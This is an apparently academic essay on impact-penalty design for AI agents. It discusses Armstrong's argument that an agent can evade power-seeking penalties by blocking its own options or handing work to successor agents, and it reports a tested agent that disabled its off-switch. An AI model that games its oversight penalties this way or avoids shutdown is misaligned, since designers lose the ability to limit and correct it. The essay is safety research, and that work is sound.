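People who commit themselves in advance usually want to stop their later self from doing something, as Odysseus did when he expected to steer toward the Sirens. Armstrong points out that his robot has no such worry, because it would never go south to the red button anyway. It restricts its options because the penalty depends on what it could do, even though the restriction doesn't change what it will do. The robot in the kitchen had the same reason to pay to remove a broom it didn't intend to use.

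The initial-state and inaction baselines create the same incentive. Nothing else moves in this gridworld, so both compare the robot's situation with the starting square, seven steps from the red button. The robot incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^7-\gamma^d|$ on every turn it is $d$ steps from the button. With the numbers in the table, the penalties on the short route total 0.937, more than the reward. But if the robot could renew a four-turn block at every step, the red button would always be seven turns away, and the robot would incur no penalties on the walk.

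Armstrong had already stated the general point in February 2020, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. If a penalty depends on an agent's potential actions, the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. A penalty meant to limit the agent's power to do something then limits only whether the agent does it. This is a problem for attainable utility preservation, which is supposed to discourage an agent from gaining power, including power it doesn't plan to use. The robot that blocks itself walks past the red button without being penalized for gaining power.

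### The cause of the incentive

In his follow-up, Armstrong explains why the restarting baseline isn't to blame. He writes the penalty as a function

$$f(\mu, A, s_t, s'_t)$$

of the environment $\mu$, the set $A$ of actions available to the agent, the current state $s_t$ and the baseline state $s'_t$. Suppose that $A$ makes no difference to $f$. With a fixed baseline state, the penalty then depends only on the current state. With the stepwise baseline it depends on the current and previous states, because the previous state determines what doing nothing would have led to. In both cases it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent gains nothing by shrinking $A$.

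For example, a designer might penalize a cleaning robot for every floor tile that is dirty now but would have been clean if the robot had done nothing on the last step. This baseline restarts at every step, but blocking the move south wouldn't reduce the penalty, because the number of dirty tiles doesn't depend on what the robot could do to them. Attainable utilities do depend on $A$, since calculating them means finding the best policy among the available actions.

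Armstrong then qualifies this result, because whether the robot counts as time-consistent depends on how one describes the block. One can describe it as a smaller set of actions that lacks "south", or keep the full set and describe the block as a different state, in which choosing "south" has the same effect as doing nothing. In the second description the set $A$ never changes, so the robot only moves to a different state, never restricts its choices, and counts as time-consistent. Its behavior and penalties are the same in both descriptions. Armstrong concludes that maximizing a reward isn't enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

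His conclusion is right about the commitment test, which can give different results for the same robot depending on how one separates actions from states. The replanning test gives the same result either way. At the start the robot plans to block itself and walk east, and at every later step it still prefers to walk east.

### Replies to the example

In his summary of the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah explained why the usual guarantee for fixed rewards doesn't seem to apply. In Armstrong's example, the block comes from outside the formal model of the environment but still affects the penalty. Including it in the model requires a state variable that records whether the robot has blocked itself. The 2019 reward then depends on that variable, which Shah thinks designers intuitively don't want. On this reading, the agent plans correctly, but its reward measures the wrong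 thing.

Turner agreed that the example points to a key problem in measuring impact. He thought that fixing it without bringing back interference or offsetting would solve much of the problem of successor agents. But he didn't think the behavior was always bad. An agent might give something up by making itself more capable in one narrow way instead of gaining power in general, which is what the designer wants. A robot that locks away its blowtorch before walking through a library also gives something up, and few people would object.

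A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up raised two doubts. The first was whether an agent could really have a free action, or a way of breaking its own legs, that the model of its available actions left out. If so, the designer has misspecified the action space, which is a separate problem from misspecifying the reward. The second was about who calculates the penalty. If something outside the agent does, it could calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. The restriction helps only if the agent can get this calculator to accept that its options have changed. But an agent that can do that might as well announce that it will never take any action with more than the minimum penalty. If the calculator accepted the announcement, it would leave out the penalized actions, and the penalty would disappear.

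Ignoring self-imposed restrictions removes the incentive in the gridworld. If the penalty is calculated as if the robot can still move south, the short route incurs 0.501 in penalties with or without the block. But the penalty then also omits real losses of ability, such as the loss from entering the one-way closet in Turner's paint example. To count the closet door and ignore the block, the designer would need a principled way to tell them apart, and Armstrong's two descriptions suggest that the formalism doesn't provide one.

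Another possible repair is to penalize only losses of ability. Approaching the red button then incurs no penalty, so at $\gamma$ = 0.9 the short route reduces the agent's return by 0.251. The block reduces it by 0.272, so the agent no longer benefits from blocking. (Below about $\gamma$ = 0.89, the twelve-turn block again gives the smaller reduction.) But Turner and colleagues had tested an agent with a penalty of this kind, and it disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any ability.

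### Stable values and the wish for fewer options

These results are compatible with Theorem 4, Turner's 2018 result about fixed plans. Suppose the robot keeps a running total of its past penalties, as in 2018, and always discounts the reward to the starting date. At the start, the short route is worth 0.861 − 0.501 = 0.360. Halfway along, half of the penalty is in the running total and half is still to come, so the route is still worth 0.360. Blocking and then walking is worth 0.589 at both times. Each plan keeps its value, as the theorem requires, and the robot prefers blocking and then walking by 0.229 throughout.

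Turner's theorem compares one plan with itself at two times, whereas Armstrong's test compares two plans at the same time, one of which begins with a restriction. The robot passes the first comparison but would give something up for the restriction in the second. It doesn't disagree with its later self, so Armstrong's example doesn't reveal a mistake in Turner's proof.

However, Armstrong first describes time inconsistency as an agent having different preferences from its future self, and his example doesn't fit that description, though it does fit his formal definition. Wanting a restriction is good evidence of a conflict with the future self for most agents that economists study, at least when nobody else is involved, but not for an agent whose score depends on its own options. The practical danger he describes is real in either case, because somebody who controls the block could charge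 the robot for it, repeatedly if the robot had to make many such trips.

Turner's 2018 penalty of 1.01 for actions that don't advance the agent's own goal would discourage this block, because blocking the move south doesn't bring the agent closer to the blue button. The 2019 reward has no such penalty. Even with that penalty, an agent might still restrict its options through an action that also advances its task, such as a robot going through a door on its route that locks behind it.

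### Successor agents

An agent can also restrict itself by handing its work to another agent that it doesn't fully control. Armstrong considered this an especially clear case of the general problem because the first agent can shape the restriction in fine detail. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he considers an agent that builds a successor and then does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, whatever its successor is doing, so any deterrent has to come from the penalties for building the successor.

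A commenter replied that this is a problem of delayed effects, which the designer can address by continuing both branches with the agent idle. If the successor affects an auxiliary reward while its maker waits, the penalty for building it will include that effect. The designer can also choose auxiliary rewards that almost any active successor would affect. The commenter concluded that an agent could build only a limited range of successors without being penalized.

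Armstrong objected that showing a penalty exists isn't enough. Designers will set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, so building a successor only has to incur a smaller penalty than the other useful things the agent could do. He also argued that the running branches constrain what the successor does but leave it free to gain abilities that the penalty would have discouraged in its maker. He doubted that anyone could give a general definition of a successor. The commenter thought no definition was necessary, as long as the penalty could detect that the world was no longer in the state it was in before the successor existed.

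The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the penalty for building a successor. Both accept that there can be a penalty and that it may miss some of what follows. How it compares with the penalty for doing the work directly depends on the auxiliary rewards and on how capable the agent is. Armstrong's small gridworlds can show that loopholes exist, but not how common they would be elsewhere. Turner's 2018 argument that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one would need support on how the two penalties compare.

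### Later work

Researchers have done little formal work on this question since 2020, and no published theorem seems to answer Armstrong's argument or establish which penalties would avoid the incentive. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the 2019 paper. Most later papers that use or discuss the penalty address other questions.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) examines environments so sensitive to the agent's behavior that almost any action leads to a different state from inaction. The penalty then discourages everything, especially for agents that can predict consequences in detail. Such an agent gains more from anything that shrinks the measured difference from inaction, which may include a restriction on itself. The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with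 Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalize the effects of one action several times.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from the 2019 formula but adjusts $\lambda$ as the system runs, using statistical methods that limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This may be a good way to choose the weight, but an agent that plans several steps ahead with today's $\lambda$ can end up abandoning its plan when $\lambda$ changes. If $\lambda$ rose sixfold when Armstrong's robot was halfway along the short route, the remaining penalty would be 1.50, while the reward, now four steps away, would be worth 1.31. The robot would then stop at the point closest to the red button. An agent that foresaw such adjustments could plan for them, but it would then have a reason to influence them, as with the changing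 impact unit.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) remarks that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and proposes to protect the recipient of the agent's care instead. It makes acceptable treatment of the recipient a constraint that comes before the agent's own objective. Armstrong's argument would still apply if a designer merely put people's options into the old formula. Suppose the robot pushes somebody in a wheelchair along the same corridor, and the penalty measures how soon that person could reach the red button. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the robot would save 0.229 by locking the way to the button for twelve turns before setting off, even though this would restrict the options of the person it was supposed to protect.
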